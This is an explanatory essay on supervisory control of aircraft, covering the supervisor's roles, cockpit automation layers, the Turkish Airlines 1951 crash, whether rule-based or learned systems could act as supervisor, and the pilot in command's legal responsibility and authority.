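# Supervisory control of aircraft: what automation can supervise and what the human must answer for

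## What supervisory control means on an aircraft

In supervisory control, one agent sets goals for an automatic controller, watches what it does and intervenes when needed. Operators of power stations and chemical plants work this way, and so do airline pilots. Before cockpit automation, pilots flew by continuously adjusting the flight controls and throttles. On modern transport aircraft, pilots still fly the takeoff and usually the landing themselves. For the rest of the flight, as Olson explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), they delegate most direct control to automatic systems.

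Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) takes the name from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff members understand them, turn them into detailed actions, and report summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The analogy does not address whether the computer also understands the directives, a question that becomes pressing when someone proposes a computer for the supervisor's own job.

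In the strict sense, supervisory control means that one or more human operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors and actuators. Closing the loop means that the computer measures the result of its last command and corrects the next one. For example, an autopilot holding 10,000 feet compares the measured altitude with the selected one and pitches the nose up or down to remove the difference. A looser definition also includes computers that turn a brief command into detailed actions, or raw data into an organized display, without that immediate feedback. The strict definition fits an autopilot best, because the computer acts on new information with only blanket authorization. The pilot has approved the aim but sees most of the individual actions only as they happen,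 if at all.

### The supervisor's five roles

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching (which Sheridan and Hennessy call "instructing"), monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose air traffic control, the ground service that keeps aircraft apart, clears a flight to descend from 35,000 to 24,000 feet.

- Planning: the crew decides which autopilot setting and which entries will carry out the clearance.
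- Teaching: a pilot dials 24,000 into the altitude window and selects that setting.
- Monitoring: the pilots watch the displays to see that the aircraft starts down, keeps a sensible speed and levels off where it should. Small adjustments along the way count as monitoring too.
- Intervening: if the aircraft does something else, a pilot selects a different setting or disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick-disengagement control for the autopilot on both control wheels, and one for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers.
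- Learning: the crew remembers that this descent needed an earlier start, and the airline feeds such experience back into its procedures.

The supervisor's roles operate on different timescales. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the supervisor monitors and adjusts in a fast inner loop, gives new instructions after intervening at intermediate intervals, and uses what they have learned to change plans only over long intervals.

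Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six supervisory functions and makes diagnosing a separate step between monitoring and intervening, whereas Olson treats diagnosis as part of monitoring. Separating the two helps anyone testing a supervisor, because noticing that the speed is wrong and working out why are different abilities.

### The layers a crew supervises

The flight controls are the lowest level. They consist of the movable surfaces on the wings and tail, and the linkages or circuits that work them. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or wheel sends electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces. This may not count as automation. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function that a human operator used to perform. It includes autopilots but excludes fly-by-wire, on the grounds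 that people stop seeing a function as automated once a machine has taken it over completely.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States regulator, uses the term "flight guidance system" for a group of functions that sit above the flight controls. The autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power. The flight director displays cues that a pilot can follow by hand, but does not move the controls itself. In *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA describes the group's purpose as helping the crew with basic control and tactical guidance. Tactical guidance concerns the next few minutes of flight more than the whole route.

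The flight management system is a computer that stores the route as a string of waypoints and guides the autopilot and engines along it. It plans the path and speeds, and the flight guidance system carries them out. Pilots type the route into the flight management system and dial short-term targets, such as a heading or an altitude, into the mode control panel below the windscreen.

Alerts and protections are separate from this stack. Alerts warn the crew of hazards, such as nearby ground or a converging aircraft, while protections intervene automatically. The most important kind of protection is envelope protection, a set of functions that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

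Sheridan and Hennessy observe that in such a hierarchy goals pass down, limitations pass up, and the reason for any decision lies one level higher. An autopilot banks left because the flight management system has sent it a new track. The track changed because the route bends at a waypoint, which a pilot entered to follow a clearance that the autopilot has no record of.

### Modes and the two pilots

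A mode is a setting of the automation that determines which target it pursues and how. For example, an aircraft can climb to the same assigned altitude in different modes. In one, the engines stay at a set thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of climb is whatever the thrust allows. In another, called vertical speed mode, the pilot selects a rate of climb, the autopilot pitches the aircraft to produce it, and the autothrust varies power to hold the speed. If the engines run short of thrust, the aircraft climbs more slowly in the first mode but loses speed in vertical speed mode.

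A mode can be active, or it can be armed to take over when a certain condition arises. Pilots select some mode changes, and others happen automatically. A display called the flight mode annunciator shows the current state. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), a circular on cockpit procedures, describes this display as the crew's source for "who is doing what." Mode confusion occurs when a crew believes one mode is active while the aircraft is in another.

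Two pilots share the supervision, one as the pilot flying and the other as the pilot monitoring. According to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path whether the automatic systems are on or off. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. Both must watch the path. They exchange roles aloud, one assigning and the other accepting, so that both know who is flying.

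Neither label is a rank. The pilot in command, usually the captain, is legally responsible for the operation and safety of the flight, even when the first officer is flying.

### One flight, from route to landing

Suppose the captain is pilot flying on a four-hour flight. The goal is set outside the cockpit, when the airline files a route and air traffic control clears it, perhaps with changes. At the gate, one pilot types the route into the flight management system and the other independently confirms the entry. The 2017 FAA circular classes this as a critical item and advises crews to finish as much of this kind of work as possible before the aircraft moves. No automatic system is steering the aircraft yet, but a wrong entry may have no visible effect until hours into the flight.

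While taxiing, both pilots check the heading, altitude and speed settings. On the runway, the captain handles both the goal and the commands, flying by hand using the flight director's cues. The first officer calls out speeds and watches the engines.

Soon after takeoff the captain engages the autopilot. The goal is still to follow the cleared route and climb to the altitude that a controller has assigned and a pilot has dialled in. The flight management system now converts this goal into a stream of targets for track and speed, and the autopilot and autothrust follow those targets by moving the control surfaces and changing the power. Both pilots check the mode annunciator after each selection.

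When a controller offers a shortcut in cruise, some airlines teach pilots to follow a drill that the 2022 FAA circular gives as an example: confirm, activate, monitor, intervene. The pilot who types in the new waypoint confirms it with the other pilot before activating it. They then watch the annunciations and the aircraft's response, and intervene if the turn is not the one they wanted.

For the descent, the controller assigns a lower altitude and a pilot sets it. The flight management system has already computed where to start down. Some aircraft types begin the descent there automatically, while others wait until a pilot pushes a knob. The automation issues the commands that hold the path. If the captain sees the speed building up, the remedy is to extend the speedbrakes, which are panels that add drag.

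Near the airport, the crew arms the approach mode. When the aircraft meets the radio beams of the instrument landing system, the autopilot follows them instead of the stored route. The first officer compares the aircraft's position with the glidepath and might call "one dot high," where a dot is a mark on the deviation scale. The captain answers "correcting" and adjusts the flight path. If the captain doesn't respond to two such calls, the airline's procedure may be for the first officer to take control, announce it and climb away for another attempt.

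The captain then usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand, so the captain again both sets the goal and issues the commands, while the other pilot checks. In an automatic landing, the autopilot keeps issuing the commands down to the runway, and both pilots check, ready to take over.

### Supervision in two directions

In that flight, the humans supervised the automation, and the automation also supervised them. If the captain had pulled the nose up too far, envelope protection could have limited the manoeuvre. How firmly it limits the crew depends on the aircraft type. According to the National Research Council, an Airbus A320 crew can override the protection only by switching off certain flight control computers, while the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits that a crew can push through.

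The supervised party can also be a machine. Sheridan and Hennessy allow for several levels of computers supervising computers. A modern example is the run-time monitor, a simple checker that watches a more complex controller and switches to a safe response when a limit is near. An older parallel is found in nuclear plants, where electronic safeguards insert the rods that shut down the reactor in an extreme abnormality, while operators take the follow-up actions and handle milder failures themselves.

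These machines perform only some of the five supervisory roles. Envelope protection monitors and intervenes. Its designers did the planning and teaching years earlier, when they chose the limits, and any learning happens when they revise those limits. The flight management system mainly plans and teaches, by working out a path and instructing the autopilot, and leaves most of the intervening to the crew.

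Sheridan and Hennessy define the supervisor as human, and they conclude that such a system can never be completely closed because the human must be able to set subgoals. Their position was partly a judgement about the systems of 1984, and defining the supervisor as human does not settle whether a machine could do the work. If we define the supervisor by its role, it is whichever agent, human or machine, holds that role over another agent's control of the aircraft.

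### Written rules and learned behaviour

What a machine supervisor could do depends partly on how its behaviour was produced. In rule-based automation, designers write the responses to sensed conditions in advance. One example is the rule "If the angle of attack passes this value, lower the nose", and another is the equation that turns an altitude error into a pitch command. The autopilots, flight management systems and protections described so far are all rule-based.

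A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network, for instance, is essentially a large set of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit the many examples developers have given it. The developers don't write rules for what the system should do at a given speed and height.

The National Research Council groups rule-based controllers and neural nets under "adaptive control," meaning techniques in which the structure of the controller changes with circumstances. That grouping is reasonable for a control engineer, but an assessor needs to separate the two. A reviewer can look up how written rules respond to a particular condition and ask the designer for the reason, but has to infer much of a learned system's behaviour from tests. Written rules can still be complex, since many readable rules can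 combine in ways that none of their designers foresaw. One aircraft may also carry both kinds, for example a learned controller inside a rule-based run-time monitor.

### The decisions to take, in order

Anyone designing or judging such an arrangement faces seven decisions. Their order matters because early choices limit later ones.

1. Whether the candidate supervisor is fit for the role. This turns on goal understanding: the ability to tell what an instruction is for, and so to notice when carrying it out would defeat its purpose.
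2. Who bears responsibility, the duty to secure a safe outcome and to answer for it, and whether that party also has the authority, the power to command or change what the aircraft does.
3. Which tasks go to the crew and which to the automation, a choice that researchers often describe on a scale of levels of automation.
4. When, if ever, the machine may override the crew by acting without or against its command.
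5. How the crew will see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next (its observability), and how readily they can redirect it without abandoning it (its directability).
6. How to keep the human able to notice trouble and carry out a takeover, resuming control from the automation.
7. What evidence would show that the whole arrangement, people included, is safe enough to fly.

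## Testing whether rule-based automation can act as the supervisor

A rule-based system already does much of the supervisor's daily work. It is harder to say whether such a system could do the whole job, because written rules work far better for some of the five roles than for others.

Rules can handle planning as long as someone has listed the options and defined how to measure success. A flight management system can compare two cruising levels by fuel and time, and a program could rank diversion airports by distance, runway length and weather. But the program could not weigh a factor its designers left out. If a passenger needed a hospital with a specialist unit and the database held no hospitals, the ranking would not reflect that need.

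Teaching is the supervisory task best suited to rules, because turning a plan into targets is mostly arithmetic. But the automation converts a wrong waypoint into track and speed targets as precisely as a correct one.

Rules also work well for monitoring when a problem can be defined by a number. A computer can compare the measured speed with the selected speed many times a second for ten hours, which no pilot can do without lapses. Diagnosis is harder because low speed can result from idle engines, ice, a blocked sensor or a mistaken entry, and a rule can identify the cause only if the designers linked that cause to the pattern of readings.

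If that diagnosis is right, the automation's prepared response may come faster than a pilot's, but a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong response. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, an automated function acting on one false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down.

A program with fixed rules does not learn, so it handles its thousandth flight the same way as its first unless people have revised it in between.

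### Rules, targets, inferred goals and purposes

People can easily confuse four abilities when they describe what a machine supervisor can do. Suppose a controller tells a crew to hold 160 knots until four miles from the runway.

- Following a rule: the autothrottle will not accelerate past the speed limit for the extended flaps. A condition holds and a fixed response follows.
- Pursuing a numerical target: the autothrottle changes the thrust until the difference between the actual speed and 160 knots disappears. This works against gusts that no designer listed, but the autothrottle has no means of checking whether 160 is the right number.
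- Inferring another agent's goal: an assistant program detects that the pilots have extended flaps, lowered the landing gear and tuned the landing beam. It concludes that they intend to land and reminds them of a missing step.
- Knowing what a goal is for: the controller wants 160 knots so that the aircraft keeps its distance from the others in the queue. If the flaps jam and the aircraft now needs 190 knots to fly safely, a pilot will decline the instruction. Spacing exists to prevent accidents, and flying too slowly would cause one.

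A designer could also write a rule for the jammed flaps, so no single example can distinguish a machine that knows the purpose from one with a good rule book. An assessor has to test conflicts that nobody wrote down, because the difference shows only there. A machine that reliably notices such conflicts understands goals in this sense, regardless of how it works inside or whether it is conscious.

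### Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour

The best-known argument that rules will not be enough comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who took part in the workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report. In 1983 he divided skilled operators' behaviour into three kinds. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022) applies this division to the cockpit.

Skill-based behaviour is practised manual control, such as holding the wings level in rough air. In rule-based behaviour, a pilot recognises a situation and selects the procedure that fits it, such as the checklist for an engine fire. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so the pilot has to use an understanding of the aircraft and of flight to work out a strategy that might work.

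Rasmussen's term "rule-based" describes how a person behaves, whereas "rule-based automation" describes where a machine's responses come from. The two categories do not correspond, since an autopilot's pitch equation is a written rule but does what a pilot does by manual skill.

Xu describes older cockpits as requiring mostly skill-based behaviour, some rule-based behaviour and a little knowledge-based behaviour. Automation reversed those proportions by taking over the work of flying the aircraft by hand and leaving pilots to monitor, choose procedures and reason about the unexpected.

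The argument against a rule-based supervisor is that its rules cover only the conditions its designers foresaw. Sooner or later a flight will meet other conditions, and the rules will produce either no response or one meant for a different situation. The supervisor must then work out what to do from the purpose of the flight and the way the aircraft behaves, which requires knowledge-based behaviour.

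Rules can work in unforeseen situations, so the claim that they fail there is the weak step in the argument. A rule such as "keep the speed above the stall" works even when the speed drops for a reason its author never imagined, because it refers only to speed. A rule fails when an event makes its terms misleading, as a false speed reading does, or makes its goal the wrong one.

Human supervisors are not dependable at this kind of reasoning either. Xu reports his earlier analysis, which combined a survey of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports and experiments in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Pilots had the basic knowledge and skills to operate the automation, and they made errors mainly in tasks that required rule- and knowledge-based behaviour. Some lacked a complete mental model of the automation. A fair test should therefore give an automated supervisor the same hard cases as a trained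 crew and compare its performance with what crews actually do in them.

### The literal-minded machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot determine whether its inputs and program describe the world it is actually in. It takes an action that fits its model, and if the real world is different, the action may be disastrous even if every later step works correctly.

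Adding rules reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because each new rule also depends on inputs and on assumptions about what they mean. Someone outside the machine has to recognise when its action is wrong for the circumstances and redirect it. The main difficulty with using a rule-based system as the supervisor is that, if it also applies its rules literally and uses the same inputs as the controller below it, nobody is left to notice that the action is wrong.

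### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots: the captain, a first officer training on the route, and an observing safety pilot. The Dutch Safety Board, in *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traced the sequence of events back to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal.

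The aircraft had two radio altimeters. The autothrottle used height readings from the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left system marked its own data as unusable. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and marked it as valid.

That number met one condition of a rule meant for the last seconds of a landing. In "retard flare" mode, the autothrottle closes the thrust levers to idle while the nose comes up for touchdown. The mode activates when four conditions hold together:

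- the radio height is below 27 feet;
- the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees;
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed;
- the aircraft is neither moving to a selected altitude nor holding one.

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it lined up at 2,000 feet with 5.5 nautical miles to go, about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. To reach the path from above, the crew switched from altitude hold to vertical speed mode and selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute. The flaps were already at 15. All four conditions now held, so the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays.

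The right-hand autopilot was in use. It received the correct height from the right-hand altimeter and kept flying the glide path. Without thrust, it could stay on the path only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft. At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and about 107 knots, the control columns began to shake, warning that a stall was near.

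The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots then disconnected it, but nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning had begun. By then the wings had stalled, and 350 feet was not enough height to recover.

In the Board's tests, this type of autothrottle responded to such a reading as its designers had intended. The rule suited an aircraft about to touch down. The result also looked right for most of the descent, because the aircraft had to lose both height and speed, and idle thrust does that. The Board estimates that this deceptive period lasted about 75 seconds. A monitor that only compared thrust and speed with the plan would not have detected a problem during that time.

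A supervisor programmed with the purpose of retard flare could have flagged the problem immediately. The mode is meant to shed the last of the speed at touchdown, but the ordinary pressure altimeters showed about 2,000 feet, the right radio altimeter was giving the correct height, and the runway was more than five miles away. An alert at that point would have come roughly a minute and a half before the stall warning. A supervisor that checked only for speed below the selected value would have given an alert 24 seconds before the stall warning, and one that waited for the frame around the speed figure to turn amber and flash would have given it nine seconds before.

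The human supervisors knew what a landing is but still missed the failure. A landing gear warning had sounded several times during the descent for no apparent reason, and the safety pilot remarked that a radio altimeter had failed. But pilots could not learn from any 737 manual that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The Board concluded that the crew could not have been expected to work out what the early warnings meant. It did not excuse them for the last 25 seconds, when the falling speed was on display and they were busy with a late landing checklist. To catch this failure, a supervisor needed to know the goal, understand how the systems were connected, and have attention to spare.

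Boeing had already seen this pattern in two reports from 2003, in which retard flare had activated at 2,100 and 1,200 feet after negative height readings. One of its safety review boards discussed the reports in June 2004. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the company decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in and recover. The design therefore relied on crews to understand the goal, but crews were not told which fault they were supposed to catch. The Board thought Boeing should have warned all operators at that point.

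### How much better rules could do

It's tempting to conclude from this accident that written rules cannot supervise. Yet two quite simple rules would probably have prevented it.

One of them was already in service on new 737s, which from 2006 carried autothrottle software that compared the two radio heights and allowed retard flare only if they differed by no more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had a different make of autothrottle and could not use the software. The Board's tests also showed that an unwanted retard flare was still possible with the software installed.

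The other rule, from the airline's own procedures, required crews in poor visibility to abandon any approach that was not stable by 1,000 feet. This approach failed the test because the flaps were not in their landing position, the thrust was too low, the checklist was unfinished and the speed was more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed. A program could test most of those conditions, and it would have called for a go-around about 40 seconds before the stall warning. The captain announced "1000" and continued the approach. This was not unusual, since crews tend to rely more on a running judgement of whether the landing is still possible than on the formal criteria, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that the Board cites.

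A program that mechanically followed the rules would have done better here than three qualified pilots, provided it did not take its height from the left radio altimeter. That altimeter read minus 8 feet, so a program using it would never have detected the aircraft passing 1,000 feet.

In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022) of the FAA finds no general theoretical basis for predicting which functions can be automated. The claim that a task will always need a human is therefore as hard to support as the claim that a machine will soon do it.

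His main example is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human experts do not work by explicit rules and so cannot pass on their expertise as rules. Kaliardos thinks the failures of expert systems, programs that tried to capture specialists' knowledge as rules, vindicated most of Dreyfus's criticisms. But he doesn't accept that the limit is permanent. Explicit rules might achieve the same result in a different way if developers understand the function well enough, and our failure to think of suitable rules does not prove that there are none. He would rely instead on demonstrations of a specific function in a specific environment.

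That argument is persuasive for narrow goals. Engineers can write down and test a goal such as "Do not enter the flare unless independent sources agree that the runway is just below", so a rule-based system can properly supervise a function of that size. The argument is less persuasive for the supervisor of a whole flight. Kaliardos himself points to "unknown unknowns", events that we can assume will happen but cannot specify, as a particular difficulty when automation takes over work that people used to do. A demonstration can miss these events because it covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

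The stable-approach rule illustrates the difficulty, because the captain must follow such procedures only as long as they do not conflict with the safety of the flight. With a fire in the cabin, continuing an unstable approach may be safer than spending another ten minutes in the air. A designer can list exceptions for fire, fuel shortage and a dying passenger, but the written procedure leaves any unlisted case to someone who knows why the rule exists.

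### Assistants that infer the crew's goals

Since the 1980s, several research groups have tried to build cockpit computers that can infer what the crew is trying to do. The Pilot's Associate, a United States military programme of that decade, was an early attempt. These projects often used a plan-goal graph, a diagram that links each goal to the plans that could achieve it and each plan to its smaller goals, down to single actions.

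The program reads the graph from the bottom up. Suppose a pilot reduces thrust and asks for a weather report from a nearby airport. Reducing thrust fits several goals, including "descend for the destination" and "slow down for turbulence". The weather request fits "prepare a diversion". The program looks for the smallest set of goals that would explain both actions, and it can then bring up the diversion charts. If no goal in the graph explains an action, the program may treat the action as a possible error.

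The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate brought intent estimation to an attack and scout helicopter. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes its Cockpit Information Manager, which estimated the crew's intent, selected display pages, decluttered the screens and allocated tasks. The paper reports pilots' opinions of these functions after full-mission simulations. Pilots' opinions matter because they will switch off an assistant that annoys them, but opinions don't measure how often the estimate was right or what happened when it was wrong.

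In Germany, Reiner Onken's group built CASSY, an assistant for civil cockpits. As Xu describes it, CASSY used expert knowledge, a model of the pilot, an assessment of conflicts between goals, and a function for recognising both intentions and errors. Recognising both matters because a pilot who departs from the expected course of action may have made an error or changed the plan. A warning is the right response to an error, but a nuisance to a pilot who has changed the plan on purpose.

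Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, reports extensive simulator tests and a successful field test on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Lenz and Onken, in *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)*, wanted CASSY's military successor to go further by interpreting and diagnosing the situation, planning and making decisions. They also tested it in a simulator. These trials are good evidence that such an assistant can run in a working cockpit and help a crew. They are much weaker evidence that it could replace the crew's judgement, because a crew was there to exercise that judgement.

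Later systems infer intentions statistically. *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems* describes a module based on a hidden Markov model, which its developers trained and evaluated on recordings of pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots' intention is the hidden state. The model can register only their inputs, and it holds two sets of probabilities: how likely each intention is to follow another, and how likely each input is under each intention. After every input, the basic calculation is:

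new weight of intention *i* = P(input given *i*) × the sum, over every earlier intention *j*, of P(*i* follows *j*) × the old probability of *j*

Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights turns them back into probabilities.

In an invented example, a model allows for a change of mind and gives "land" a probability of 0.9 and "divert" 0.1. The pilot then opens the page for an alternate airport, which crews do at this stage 5 per cent of the time if they intend to land and 60 per cent of the time if they intend to divert. The weights are now 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for landing and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for diverting. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so a single keystroke has made diverting the more likely intention.

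The calculation always divides its confidence among the intentions on the list. If the pilots are circling to burn off fuel and the list has no entry for that, the answer will still be "land" or "divert". An "unknown" category helps a little, but even a perfect guess at what the crew wants doesn't establish whether they should want it. On flight 1951, an ideal intention recogniser would have correctly concluded that the crew meant to land, but this would have helped only if the system had then checked whether the idle thrust was appropriate for the landing.

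The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where this German research continues, does claim this further step, describing its assistants as having an understanding of the overall mission goal. The assistants are meant to hold back while the crew performs well and to intervene more strongly as a situation becomes urgent. Kaliardos argues that words like "understand" and "aware" have little engineering value until someone translates them into criteria that an evaluator can check. The FAA already refuses "situation awareness" on its own as the stated function of a cockpit display. For a traffic display, it expects a statement of what pilots will do with the information, such as finding another aircraft through the window. A claim that an assistant understands the mission goal should be made just as specific.

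### Who may set the work objective

Even if an assistant knew the purpose of a flight, whether it may decide that purpose would be a separate question. Onken and his colleague Axel Schulte approach this question through the "work objective", the result the whole job is meant to produce, such as bringing these passengers safely to Amsterdam.

They distinguish two modes of using cognitive automation, meaning automation that takes on mental tasks as well as control tasks. In one, the machine works below the human. A helicopter crew might tell an unmanned aircraft to "search this valley", and an onboard agent turns the task into headings and altitudes and reports back. In the other, the machine works beside the human as an assistant, has information about the work objective and helps to pursue it. In both modes, only people set the work objective, either the operator or whoever gives the operator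 orders.

This view is about how people ought to arrange the work, so it would hold even if a machine became very good at choosing objectives. It also lets the machine decide a lot. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the human to be able to set subgoals as well, but under Onken and Schulte's scheme, an assistant could work out a new route or runway by itself, as long as the flight's overall purpose was still the one people had set.

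A flight with no conscious pilot is the hard case. For airliners with a single pilot, Xu would keep final control with humans. If the pilot became incapacitated, the onboard system would find a suitable airport and land, while an operator on the ground watched and could take over. The destination would then change without any order from the cockpit. People arguably still set the objective, because designers and regulators decided beforehand that survival takes priority over the schedule once the pilot is incapacitated. The system only detects when that rule applies, but it could be wrong, and a false detection of incapacitation would be another instance of Wiener's problem.

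### Learned systems: understanding or wider coverage?

Xu suggests that machine learning, unlike automation that follows fixed, prewritten rules, could in principle cope with situations its designers did not foresee, if it were trained on enough records of experienced pilots handling failures. He also warns that such systems can produce uncertain outputs. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA similarly expects new automation to reduce some risks but introduce others through its complexity and the changes to pilots' tasks.

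DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes recent European trials in which an "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot", developed in a project called DARWIN, was used on crewed flights for the first time. The project partners tested this digital assistant in simulated emergencies over several flights. They aim to reduce workload in cockpits that may one day have fewer pilots.

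Another project, JARVIS, tested an assistant called AIR-DA in flight simulations. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, lists what the team recorded over three phases of flight: where the pilots looked, what strategic decisions they made, their workload and situational awareness, and how much they trusted the system. DLR (2025) describes cockpit-assistant trials with the same measures. Both announcements predate the results.

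Those are sensible things to measure in an assistant, and they will show whether pilots work better with it. Even excellent results would not show whether a machine can act as the supervisor, because a calm crew that trusts its assistant may still be the only one noticing when an instruction has stopped making sense. The label "AI-based" also doesn't establish whether a system follows written rules or uses a trained network, since people use it for both.

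In a case like flight 1951, the benefit of training a network would depend on the faults included in its training. A network trained only on flights with healthy altimeters could learn that a tiny radio height means landing, and it would then close the throttles as the written rule did. If its training included altimeter faults, it might learn to give less weight to a height that conflicts with all the other data. That would improve safety without an engineer having to write the rule, but it would only extend the range of faults the system can handle. It would be evidence that the system understands the goal only if the same system also handled kinds of conflict that were absent from its training.

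Language models make the distinction harder to draw. Their training text may include flying manuals, accident reports and explanations of why procedures exist, so a model may explain well what retard flare is for. It may still fail to act on that purpose when the numbers conflict with it and there are 90 seconds left. A model that has read about Turkish Airlines 1951 may also give the right answer in a replay only because it recognises the accident. An assessor therefore needs to use invented faults and score what the model does with the aircraft as well as what it writes.

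None of this rules out a learned supervisor. Kaliardos's point about prediction applies to trained systems as much as to rules. He notes that speech recognition had no sound basis for forecasts in its early years and gained one through long use. A learned system could qualify for the supervisor's role in the same way, one function at a time.

### A test for a proposed machine supervisor

The following checks work well in a simulator and apply equally to rules, trained networks and mixtures of the two. A qualified crew should fly the same cases so that the machine's score can be compared with the crew's.

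1. Write down the purpose. For every instruction the system will accept, state what it is for in terms that an evaluator can measure. If the developers cannot do this, stop here.
2. Falsify one input. Supply a wrong sensor value that carries a "valid" mark while other sources contradict it. The system should question the value before acting on it, or at least while there is time to recover.
3. Make the right action wrong. Give an ordinary instruction in circumstances where obeying it would defeat its purpose. Then run a near-identical case in which obeying is correct, because a system that objects to everything would pass the first half.
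4. Produce the right result for the wrong reason. Arrange a fault whose early effects match the plan, as idle thrust did at Schiphol, and record how long the system takes to object.
5. Change the crew's mind. Have the pilots alter their plan for a good reason that is missing from the system's list of intentions. It should ask or adapt, and it should not steer them back to the old plan.
6. Use outsiders' cases. People who did not build the system should write the scenarios for checks 2 to 5, and keep them out of its rules and its training data.
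7. Grant roles separately. A system that passes only on a bounded function may supervise that function. If it fails check 3 or check 5, somebody who knows what the flight is for has to remain above it, with the information and the time to step in.

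## Assigning responsibility and matching it with authority

Aviation law puts the pilot in command above the automation. Whether the pilot can carry out that role depends on how designers have arranged the rest of the cockpit.

### What the law requires

Section 91.3 of the United States federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot directly responsible for how the aircraft is flown and gives them the final say over it. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who does so must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one.

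The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, gives the pilot in command both responsibility and authority. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) makes the pilot in command responsible for flying by the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains responsible after handing the flying to the first officer or an autopilot. The pilot in command may depart from the rules where safety makes this absolutely necessary, and has final authority over the aircraft while in command. The pilot in command also remains responsible for avoiding a collision when a collision avoidance system advises the manoeuvre. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the final-authority sentence word for word.

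The emergency power lets a person who understands the rules' purpose make exceptions that no rule lists. With smoke in the cabin, for example, a captain may exceed the usual speed limit to reach a runway sooner.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the airline is responsible for operational control, which means starting, conducting and ending flights. During the flight, the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane, and the airline's duties do not reduce that responsibility.

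### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and legal liability are easy to confuse. Responsibility for the outcome is a duty before and during the flight. A captain with smoke in the cabin, for example, has to get everyone down safely. Accountability comes afterwards, when the captain explains what happened and why. One example is the written report under section 91.3, which a pilot may have to submit even after doing everything right. Legal liability concerns the consequences a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, a fine or the loss of a licence.

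Responsibility for safety and liability for compensation can fall on different parties. The captain is responsible for the safety of passengers on an international flight, and if one dies, investigators establish what went wrong. The Montreal Convention of 1999 generally makes the airline pay compensation for the death, up to a set amount, even if nobody was at fault.

A designer needs to distinguish liability from responsibility because contracts and insurance can move liability without making anyone safer. Even if a manufacturer agrees to pay for every accident its autothrottle causes, somebody still has to notice when the airspeed is falling.

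### Delegating authority and keeping responsibility

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, summarized the legal position in a 2026 conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). She said a human can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She pointed out that section 91.3 places this responsibility on remote pilots as well, regardless of how much automation they use.

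A captain who engages the autopilot for a descent gives it authority to move the controls, and revokes that authority by pressing the disconnect button. The captain's duty to the passengers doesn't change throughout. It is also the same when the first officer flies the descent but, unlike an autopilot, the first officer is a licensed pilot with their own sense of duty, who can object to a bad instruction and has to answer for their own mistakes.

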